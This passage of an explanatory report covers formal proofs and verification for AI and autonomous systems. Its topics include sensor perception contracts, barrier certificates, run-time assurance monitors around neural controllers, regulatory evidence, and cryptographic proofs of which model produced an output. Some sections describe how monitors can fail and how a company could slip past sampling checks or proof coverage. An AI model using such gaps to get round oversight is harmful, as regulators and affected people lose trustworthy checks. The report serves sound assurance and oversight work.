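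The proof requires every reading to satisfy the contract, but only 92.4% of the sampled readings did. The rate was 98.6% across the roughly 30,000 readings from the 30 landings, leaving about 14 violations per landing. Because of these violations, the strict guarantee did not apply to the landings. One landing went outside the region calculated to contain it, but was still safe, probably because an occasional bad reading matters little if the next one is good. The direct evidence of safety is 30 successes in simulation, which support a failure rate below about 10%. The contract was more useful for finding the dangerous glare.

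A contract can also correct mistakes while a car is moving. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes software that works out which true states could have produced each reading, then acts as if the riskiest of them were true. If a foggy image could mean a gap of 25 to 40 metres, the car drives as though the gap were 25 metres.

They tested this in a driving simulator with three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, or 54 combinations. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. When the neural networks handled perception, it crashed or left its lane in 45, though five of the six kinds of weather were chosen to be extreme. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of those 45 and made the journeys only 2.8% longer on average. It failed in the other 12, where the true state was not among those the software treated as possible.

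Miao and colleagues prove that the correction always works if the contract holds. They trace all 12 remaining failures to cases where the contract did not hold, so a stronger theorem would not have prevented any of them.

Reliable Robotics' *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report* covers flight tests of equipment for detecting other aircraft. The ground radars tested met the accuracy requirements for distance and direction but generally not for elevation, which matters when one aircraft has to pass above another. They also lost track of aircraft for reasons the testers could not identify. An engineer can write a contract that allows for a known error in elevation, but it is much harder to set a limit on tracking gaps with no known cause.

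Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hope to manage sensor errors with independent systems, such as a camera and a radar. If each makes a dangerous mistake about once in 32,000 hours, both will make one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testing each system separately then takes around 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of billions. As with proof checkers, a shared cause of failure removes much of this benefit. If heavy rain makes the second system fail in just 1% of the hours when the first does, both fail together about 300 times as often.

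### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

To prove that a controller stays safe, engineers often look for a single number that summarises how much room it has left. Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v, with the obstacle d metres ahead and brakes that can slow the car by b. Define

h = d − v²/(2b)

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle and can brake at a constant deceleration b. The function h is the distance that would remain between them if the car braked to a stop now. At 20 m/s, with b at 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop, so h is 10 metres when the obstacle is 60 metres away. While the car brakes at b, the gap and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. The car therefore never hits the obstacle if its controller starts braking before h falls below zero. A function like h is called a barrier certificate because, under such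 a controller, it can never go from positive to negative.

A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles where it should. Suppose a lane-keeping controller halves the car's distance from the centre of the lane every second. The square of that distance is a Lyapunov function. It falls by three quarters each second and keeps shrinking towards zero, so the car must return to the centre. A car that starts 1 metre from the centre is about 6 centimetres from it after four seconds.

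Formulas this simple are rare. An aircraft's motion may involve a dozen variables that affect each other, so researchers train neural networks to serve as barrier or Lyapunov functions. Miao and colleagues cite one project that learned both directly from the readings of sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Training only produces a candidate, which a verifier must then confirm meets the required conditions in every state. Any counterexample it finds can be used for more training. The proof doesn't rely on the training, but it does rely on the equations for how the vehicle moves. If rain reduces b from 4 to 2, the car in the example needs 100 metres to stop, so the certificate's margin of 10 metres was wrong by 50.

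### Handing over to a simpler controller

Like the warehouse cart, a vehicle can have a monitor that switches control from an unverified neural network to a simpler, verified controller. Aerospace engineers call this run-time assurance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

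*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents an example system that the aerospace company Collins built for a taxiing aircraft. A neural network finds the centre line in camera images and steers. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's position separately, using GPS, conventional image processing and motion sensors, and a selector picks the most reliable estimate. If the aircraft seems likely to leave the runway, the system orders it to slow down or stop. The engineers generated the selector, along with a proof that it is correct, from a formal specification.

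To test the design, Cofer's team deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and then ran it at 4 p.m. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer reports no failure rates, so the test shows that the design can work but not how often it does.

Stopping is a good fallback on a taxiway, but an aircraft in the air can't stop, and a car that halts in the fast lane creates a new danger. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network they guard. They clearly can for a geofence, which keeps a drone inside a fixed area. This is much harder for a monitor that has to recognise pedestrians, because it may need a neural network of its own.

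Some fighter jets already use a related system, Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. In a NASA flight campaign with small aircraft, described by Ancel (2024), onboard software detected hazards and commanded manoeuvres to avoid them.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the safety of a planned test in which a neural network would control a jet flying in formation with another aircraft, with collision-avoidance and geofence software as safeguards. The plan assumes that the only other traffic nearby is a photo aircraft, that the lead aircraft flies reasonably and that nobody is trying to interfere. A human pilot flies the jet to and from the test area. These precautions are sensible for a first flight, but each one excludes something that an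 airliner has to handle.

One candidate for the test was the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA later announced that AI pilots had flown this aircraft on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were on board and did not have to take over during the dogfights. Even if all 21 flights had been flawless, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 13% per flight. That is far too few flights to show whether the monitors' assumptions hold.

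### What operators and regulators rely on

Operators of driverless taxis mostly argue from crash statistics, the method RSS was meant to replace, and they have much more data than in 2017. Waymo reported that its cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver by June 2025. By its own estimate, they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is strong evidence about injuries, but deaths are much rarer. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive roughly 240 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower.

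The rules mostly call for tests, documents and audits. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways. It sets some requirements by formula. At 60 km/h, for instance, a car must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the one in front. With the braking figures used earlier, RSS would require 30.2 metres, but if the car's own brakes can be relied on for 5 m/s² instead of 4, it would require only 22.4 metres. Whether the UN distance counts as safe therefore depends on an assumption about brakes that no theorem can establish. To show that a car complies, its maker submits safety documents for audit and the car undergoes track and road tests, but the regulation does not require a formal proof.

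National laws differ more in who decides whether a vehicle is safe than in what evidence they require. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard concerns outcomes and does not mention proof. In the United States, makers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and the regulator collects crash reports. Nautilus reports nearly 400 crashes and six deaths involving cars with some form of automated control in the ten months to May 2022.

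Proof carries a little more weight in aviation. In 2023, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, and Collins studied how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning, and EASA's guidance treats them as one possible kind of evidence. The industry standard ASTM F3269 sets out how to put a monitor and a fallback around a function too complex to verify. According to Cofer's slides, the aim is to persuade the US aviation regulator to let manufacturers update such a function without recertifying the whole aircraft. That would be a large practical benefit of verifying the monitor.

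### Measuring how often assumptions fail

Dickson and Ammann disagree partly about how often the assumptions behind a proof fail in ordinary use, and nobody has published that rate. Operators of driverless fleets could measure it. A regulator could ask each operator to record every time the car in front braked harder than the safety model allows or a sensor's reading broke its contract. To show with 95% confidence that cars in front exceed the model's braking limit less than once in 100,000 hours, a fleet would need to drive 300,000 hours without such an event. At 30 mph that is 9 million miles, which a large operator can drive in weeks.

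Proof could have an advantage over counting crashes. A proof's assumptions fail more often than people die in crashes, so measuring how often they fail takes fewer miles. Those measurements also don't have to start again after every software update, as long as the new software doesn't change how other people drive. If it makes the car hesitate at junctions, for example, nearby drivers may behave differently and the old figures may no longer apply.

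For aircraft, researchers could set a perception contract in advance and test it at airports that were not used to create it. About 3,000 landings without a breach would support a breach rate below one in 1,000. Researchers could also deliberately violate assumptions, for example by testing with worn brakes or a low sun, and measure how often the monitor detects the violation in time.

If contracts fail on one trip in 1,000 and monitors miss most of the failures, Dickson is right that the guarantees mean little outside the model. He would also have a point if engineers could make a contract reliable only by excluding so much weather that the aircraft could seldom land. Ammann's approach works for vehicles if contracts rarely fail and monitors catch nearly all of the failures. Regulators would then have good reason to accept a proof together with the measured failure rate of its assumptions.

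## Whether a regulator can rely on a proof it did not produce

A carmaker could send its regulator a valid proof that covers less than the law requires, or that concerns software no longer in the cars. The regulator didn't write the proof and usually can't see inside the system. Before acting on the proof, it has to establish that:

- the specification expresses the legal duty
- the assumptions hold where people use the system
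- a checker it trusts accepts the proof
- the proof is about the system in use
- the system is still the same one after updates

American lending law contains a duty precise enough to take through all five. Regulation B, which bans discrimination in lending, lets a lender use applicants' ages in a statistically sound scoring system but forbids treating an age of 62 or more as a "negative factor". Suppose a lender scores applicants with a small neural network, keeps the weights secret, and tells the regulator it can prove that the network obeys this rule.

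### The age rule as a formula

Regulation B bars lenders from treating older applicants' age as a negative factor. A lender does this if it treats their age less favourably than its own experience with borrowers warrants, or less favourably than the age of the younger group it favours most.

The comparison with younger applicants is easy to formalise. Let S(x, a) be the score of an applicant with age a and other details x. The lender has to prove that

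S(x, a) ≥ S(x, b) for every x, every a ≥ 62 and every b from 18 to 61

The age a neural network favours most may differ between applicants, so the formula compares older applicants with every younger age.

The part about experience depends on loan records. If older borrowers repay better than anyone else, giving them the same score as younger borrowers satisfies the formula but may still break the rule.

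The formula also keeps everything except age fixed. A network that takes 30 points off anyone whose income is a pension satisfies it, because x, which includes the source of income, is the same on both sides. Most of the people who lose points would be over 62. Another paragraph of Regulation B forbids lenders to discount income because it is a pension, so the lender could have a valid proof and still be violating the regulation.

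The regulator also needs to check the proof's assumptions. The proof might cover only incomes up to $500,000 and assume that the recorded age is right. If the lender's database stores missing dates of birth as age 0, a 70-year-old with no recorded date of birth gets a score that the formula doesn't cover. If loan officers can override the score, the proof doesn't cover their decisions. The proof won't reveal these gaps, but the regulator can investigate them by inspecting a random sample of files.

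### Proof-carrying code

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula worked out how a computer can safely run a program from a stranger:

1. The host computer's owner publishes a safety policy, which sets out what a program may do and what must be true when it starts and finishes.
2. The program's author compiles it and proves that the result obeys the policy.
3. The host works out, from the code it received, what has to be true for that code to be safe, and checks that the attached proof establishes it.
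4. If the check succeeds, the host can run the program as often as it likes without checking it again.

The host derives the statement to be proved from the code it receives, so if someone alters the program in transit, the old proof will usually fail. In the few cases where the altered program still passes, it is also safe.

Necula's demonstration used hand-optimised machine code that adds up a list, and a policy limiting how the code may use memory. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, by Necula and Lee, applied the idea to an operating system that accepts code from untrusted sources. In both cases the party at risk wrote the policy. A lending regulator should likewise write the age formula itself, or at least approve it, because a lender that chose its own formula could leave out whatever was hard to prove.

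But proof-carrying code protects a host that runs the program itself. The lender runs its network on its own computers, so it could send the regulator one network and use another. It also doesn't want to send the weights.

### Fingerprints and attestation

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If the lender's proof includes the fingerprint of the network it covers, anyone can tell that it doesn't apply to next month's retrained version. The regulator could require a new proof before the lender switches to that version.

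A fingerprint identifies a file, but it doesn't show which file a server has loaded. Hardware attestation addresses this by having the chip calculate a fingerprint of the software as it loads and sign the result with a secret key the manufacturer built in. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, modern processors and some AI chips can already do this. Anthropic describes a related use, in which a server can read a customer's data only after it has been verified as trustworthy.

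Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation moves trust to the chip maker, including its keys, its firmware and its defences against leaks. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* adds that Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protections it claims for its H100 chip. That exclusion matters when a lender keeps the chips in its own building, because the lender then has full physical access to them. Attestation is still good evidence that no outside hacker or careless engineer has loaded the wrong version.

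### Proving which model gave the answer

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The lender could publish a commitment, a fingerprint of its network's weights that reveals nothing about them. With each decision, it would send a proof that the committed network produced the score from the application.

*zkComposer* (2026) notes that people who use a model verified for fairness also need a way to confirm that their answers come from that model. The lender therefore needs two proofs about the same commitment, one that the network satisfies the age formula and one that it produced the score. Together they show that the score came from a network that satisfies the formula, without revealing the weights to anyone outside the company. This would narrow the audit gap, at least for properties that can be stated precisely.

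Proofs about the properties of a hidden network are now practical for small networks. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that takes about five minutes to prove that a network with 2.9 million parameters is locally robust. Checking the proof takes ten seconds. An earlier system for proving fairness could handle only about 100 parameters. PANDA saves time by searching for bounds on the network's outputs in the ordinary way, then proving only that the bounds are valid.

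Each of PANDA's robustness proofs covers a small region around one input, but the age rule applies to every applicant. The lender would have to divide applicants into many regions and compare two copies of the network in each. At five minutes per region, 1,000 regions would take about three and a half days, which is acceptable because the lender needs the proof only once per version.

#### Checking a calculation without repeating it

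Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To check a claim that C is the product of matrices A and B, a checker can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, computing AB the usual way takes a trillion multiplications, but this test takes 300 million. If C is wrong and each number in r is drawn at random from the integers modulo a prime p, the two sides agree with probability at most 1/p. Real systems use more elaborate random tests that also don't require the checker to store the matrices.

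These methods need exact arithmetic, and language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every step. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding 4 and 4 first gives 1,010. A server may change the order of such steps depending on how many requests it is handling. Developers of proof systems therefore usually replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers and fixed rounding rules.

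#### How fast it is

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388.3 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Two systems described in November 2026 handle much larger models: FlashProve, the prototype from Anthropic and its partners, and Sable (Solberg, 2026).

| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
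|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | About 110 tokens a second | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17–21 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds | No |

FlashProve and Sable each need only one graphics processor, though not the same kind. FlashProve's average of about nine seconds is taken over batches of 24 requests, so by Solberg's figures a whole batch takes nearly four minutes. FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model.

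Proving a reply still takes far more computing than generating it. Help Net Security puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the computing needed to run the model, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Few companies would prove every reply at that rate, but a regulator could pick one reply in 1,000 at random, after the company has sent it, and demand a proof. With an overhead of 72 times, this would add about 7% to the company's computing bill. If the company had secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of a million replies, the chance that all 1,000 checks missed it would be about 1 in 23,000.

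For this to work, the company has to serve its customers the whole-number version of the model, because the proofs don't cover the ordinary version's outputs. Solberg found that the whole-number and ordinary versions of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. The loss in performance may still be small, since whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

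Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid this by checking random pieces of the ordinary model's computation, with an allowance for rounding. By default, the method is designed to catch a company that gets at least half of the computation wrong. If half of the pieces are wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A company that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would still have less than one chance in a trillion of passing.

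But the company can get just under half of the computation wrong on every reply and still pass. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, make much more than half of it wrong. That may be good enough for a customer who wants the model they paid for, but it is less reassuring to someone refused a loan, because one altered step could have changed the decision. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth takes about 6.6 times as many checks.

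The full proofs also have gaps in what they cover. FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time and requires the model to choose words without randomness. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, and a company could cut a reply short and prove the shorter version. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops, but they leak information. After about 20,000 proofs, someone could reconstruct secret weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

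None of these systems shows that the answer is right.

### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train a model to answer a question and then convince a separate program, the verifier, that the answer is correct. The verifier sends the model one or more queries and accepts or rejects the answer based on the replies.

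One of their models finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and a model could prove it by supplying the equation

6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84

The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that the equation correctly writes 6 as a sum of multiples of the two. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model answered 3, it could not supply such an equation, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

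For any given question, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, whichever model supplies the proof. The model's success at producing accepted proofs is measured only on average. If it produces them for a fraction β of typical questions, it answers at least a fraction β − s of those questions correctly. With β = 0.95 and a negligible s, 5% of the questions would end without an accepted proof, and a person could handle those.

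This arrangement suits a regulator well because the protection comes from the verifier. The developer can retrain the model every week or replace it without a new proof about the model. The regulator only has to examine the verifier and make sure that nobody acts on an answer it rejected.

Somebody has to write the verifier, though, which requires defining a correct answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that this line of work relies on verifiers designed by hand. A verifier for the apixaban dose would be easy to write. Nobody can write one that determines whether an applicant deserves a loan, although a verifier could confirm that the lender applied a published scoring formula correctly.

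### How aviation gives credit for proof

Aviation regulators already have rules for accepting proofs from companies. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, relies heavily on testing. A supplement, DO-333 (RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, 2011), lets a manufacturer use formal analysis to meet some of the same objectives. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, explains that the supplement applies only when formal analysis replaces some testing, and that the result should be at least as good as the conventional approach.

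The manufacturer has to meet several conditions, one of which is using a sound method. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* explains that only sound methods count as formal analysis, so a tool that sometimes "proves" false properties doesn't qualify. NASA funded research into how manufacturers could show regulators that their tools meet such standards, including a simulated approval of two sets of tools.

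A manufacturer that drops tests in favor of a proof must also find other ways to look for code that no requirement calls for. Testers measure which parts of a program their tests have run, and a part that no test reaches may do something unintended. A proof that the program meets its requirements may not reveal code like this.

The manufacturer must also show that what it proved about the source code still holds for the compiled program on the aircraft. Military Embedded Systems describes a detailed process for meeting both conditions with SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. The developers have discussed this process with the American and European aviation regulators.

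An AI regulator could adopt all of these conditions. Requiring soundness would exclude verification tools that gave wrong answers in the annual competition, at least until their makers had fixed them. The rule about compiled programs would exclude a proof about a whole-number network if the company runs the floating-point one. Experience with DO-333 also suggests that publishing rules is not enough. After its publication, NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write worked examples for manufacturers and regulators, because it expected both groups to need more guidance (NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* presents the results).

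### What AI laws and standards say about proof

General AI rules give much less guidance on formal proof than aviation's do. The main ones treat it as follows:

| Instrument | What it calls for | Place for formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People who can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Not mentioned, and no substitute for the people |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems | Not required, but could support a claim of robustness |
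| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluation of the most powerful general-purpose models, including adversarial testing | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | A method for assessing the robustness of neural networks | The subject of the standard, which is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework for managing catastrophic risks | Not required, but a developer could cite a proof |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No legal duty to supply any, since the accord is voluntary |

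The EU AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so a European lender with a similar network would have to satisfy Articles 14 and 15 once those duties take effect in December 2027. Article 15 mentions backup plans and protection against inputs designed to fool a model. A verified fallback or a robustness certificate would be relevant evidence, but the Article doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

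Standards could fill that gap. Under the Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is a ready starting point because it describes how to choose a robustness property, apply formal methods to it and interpret the result. A European standard could add the conditions from DO-333 and specify which tests a proof may replace.

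Anthropic says the framework it published under SB 53 covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and grades models by their capabilities. Nobody can formally define most of these risks, so it is reasonable that the law doesn't require proof. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could violate that rule by calling a model "mathematically proven safe" after verifying only the firewall around it.

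Two California bills from 2025 dealt with who would judge the evidence. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Neither bill depended on formal proof, but SB 813 raises the question, common to any certification system, of how far a certificate should protect its holder.

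### Who writes the specification and who answers for harm

For the age rule, lawmakers set the duty and officials wrote a definition that is nearly a formula. Most duties are defined less precisely. If the law says only that a power grid must be "acceptably safe", whoever picks the number for the specification decides how much risk the public bears.

Ammann treats whether a regulator can rely on another organisation's proof as an open problem in ARIA's programme. ARIA is looking for ways to let the people affected deliberate over acceptable risks, and to combine their preferences when they disagree or can't say exactly what they want. She also asks how a proof can remain convincing when it passes from one organisation to another, since a regulator needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. A further worry is that institutions might adopt verified systems faster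 than they can govern them, leaving people with no way to contest the results.

People can't easily contest a proof if they don't know what it covers. Suppose the lender refuses a 67-year-old applicant because her income is a pension, and tells her it has mathematically proved that it complies with the law on age discrimination. The theorem is true, but the lender has still treated her unlawfully. To challenge the decision, she needs to know that the formula compares only people with the same kind of income.

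The lender should answer to her, because the duty not to discriminate falls on the lender whether or not it has a proof. Responsibility among the other parties should depend on what went wrong:

| Failure | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The formula left out part of the duty | Whoever approved it as a full statement of the duty |
| An assumption failed in use | The lender, which can monitor its own records and staff |
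| The checker accepted an invalid proof | Whoever chose the checker, and its maker |
| The lender used a different network, or updated it without a new proof | The lender |

A regulator that approves formulas therefore takes on some of the responsibility, which may make it reluctant to approve any. It could limit the risk by approving a formula only for the part of the duty it expresses. For the age rule, that would be the comparison with younger applicants.

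Any legal protection should cover only what the certificate proves. A court could reasonably presume that a lender with a valid certificate did not mark down applicants for their age alone. If the certificate protected the lender against every discrimination claim, the woman with the pension would lose her case even though the proof did not cover her claim.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for physical harm caused by defects, even if they weren't careless. Someone injured by a verified drug pump would not have to find an error in the proof, because a pump that meets its specification can still be defective.

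Regulators can make certificates harder to misread by requiring a short plain-language statement on each one. The lender's might read: "For the network with this fingerprint, raising an applicant's age from under 62 to 62 or over, with every other detail unchanged, never lowers the score. This covers incomes up to $500,000. It does not cover errors in an applicant's record, decisions by staff, or how the network treats pensions."
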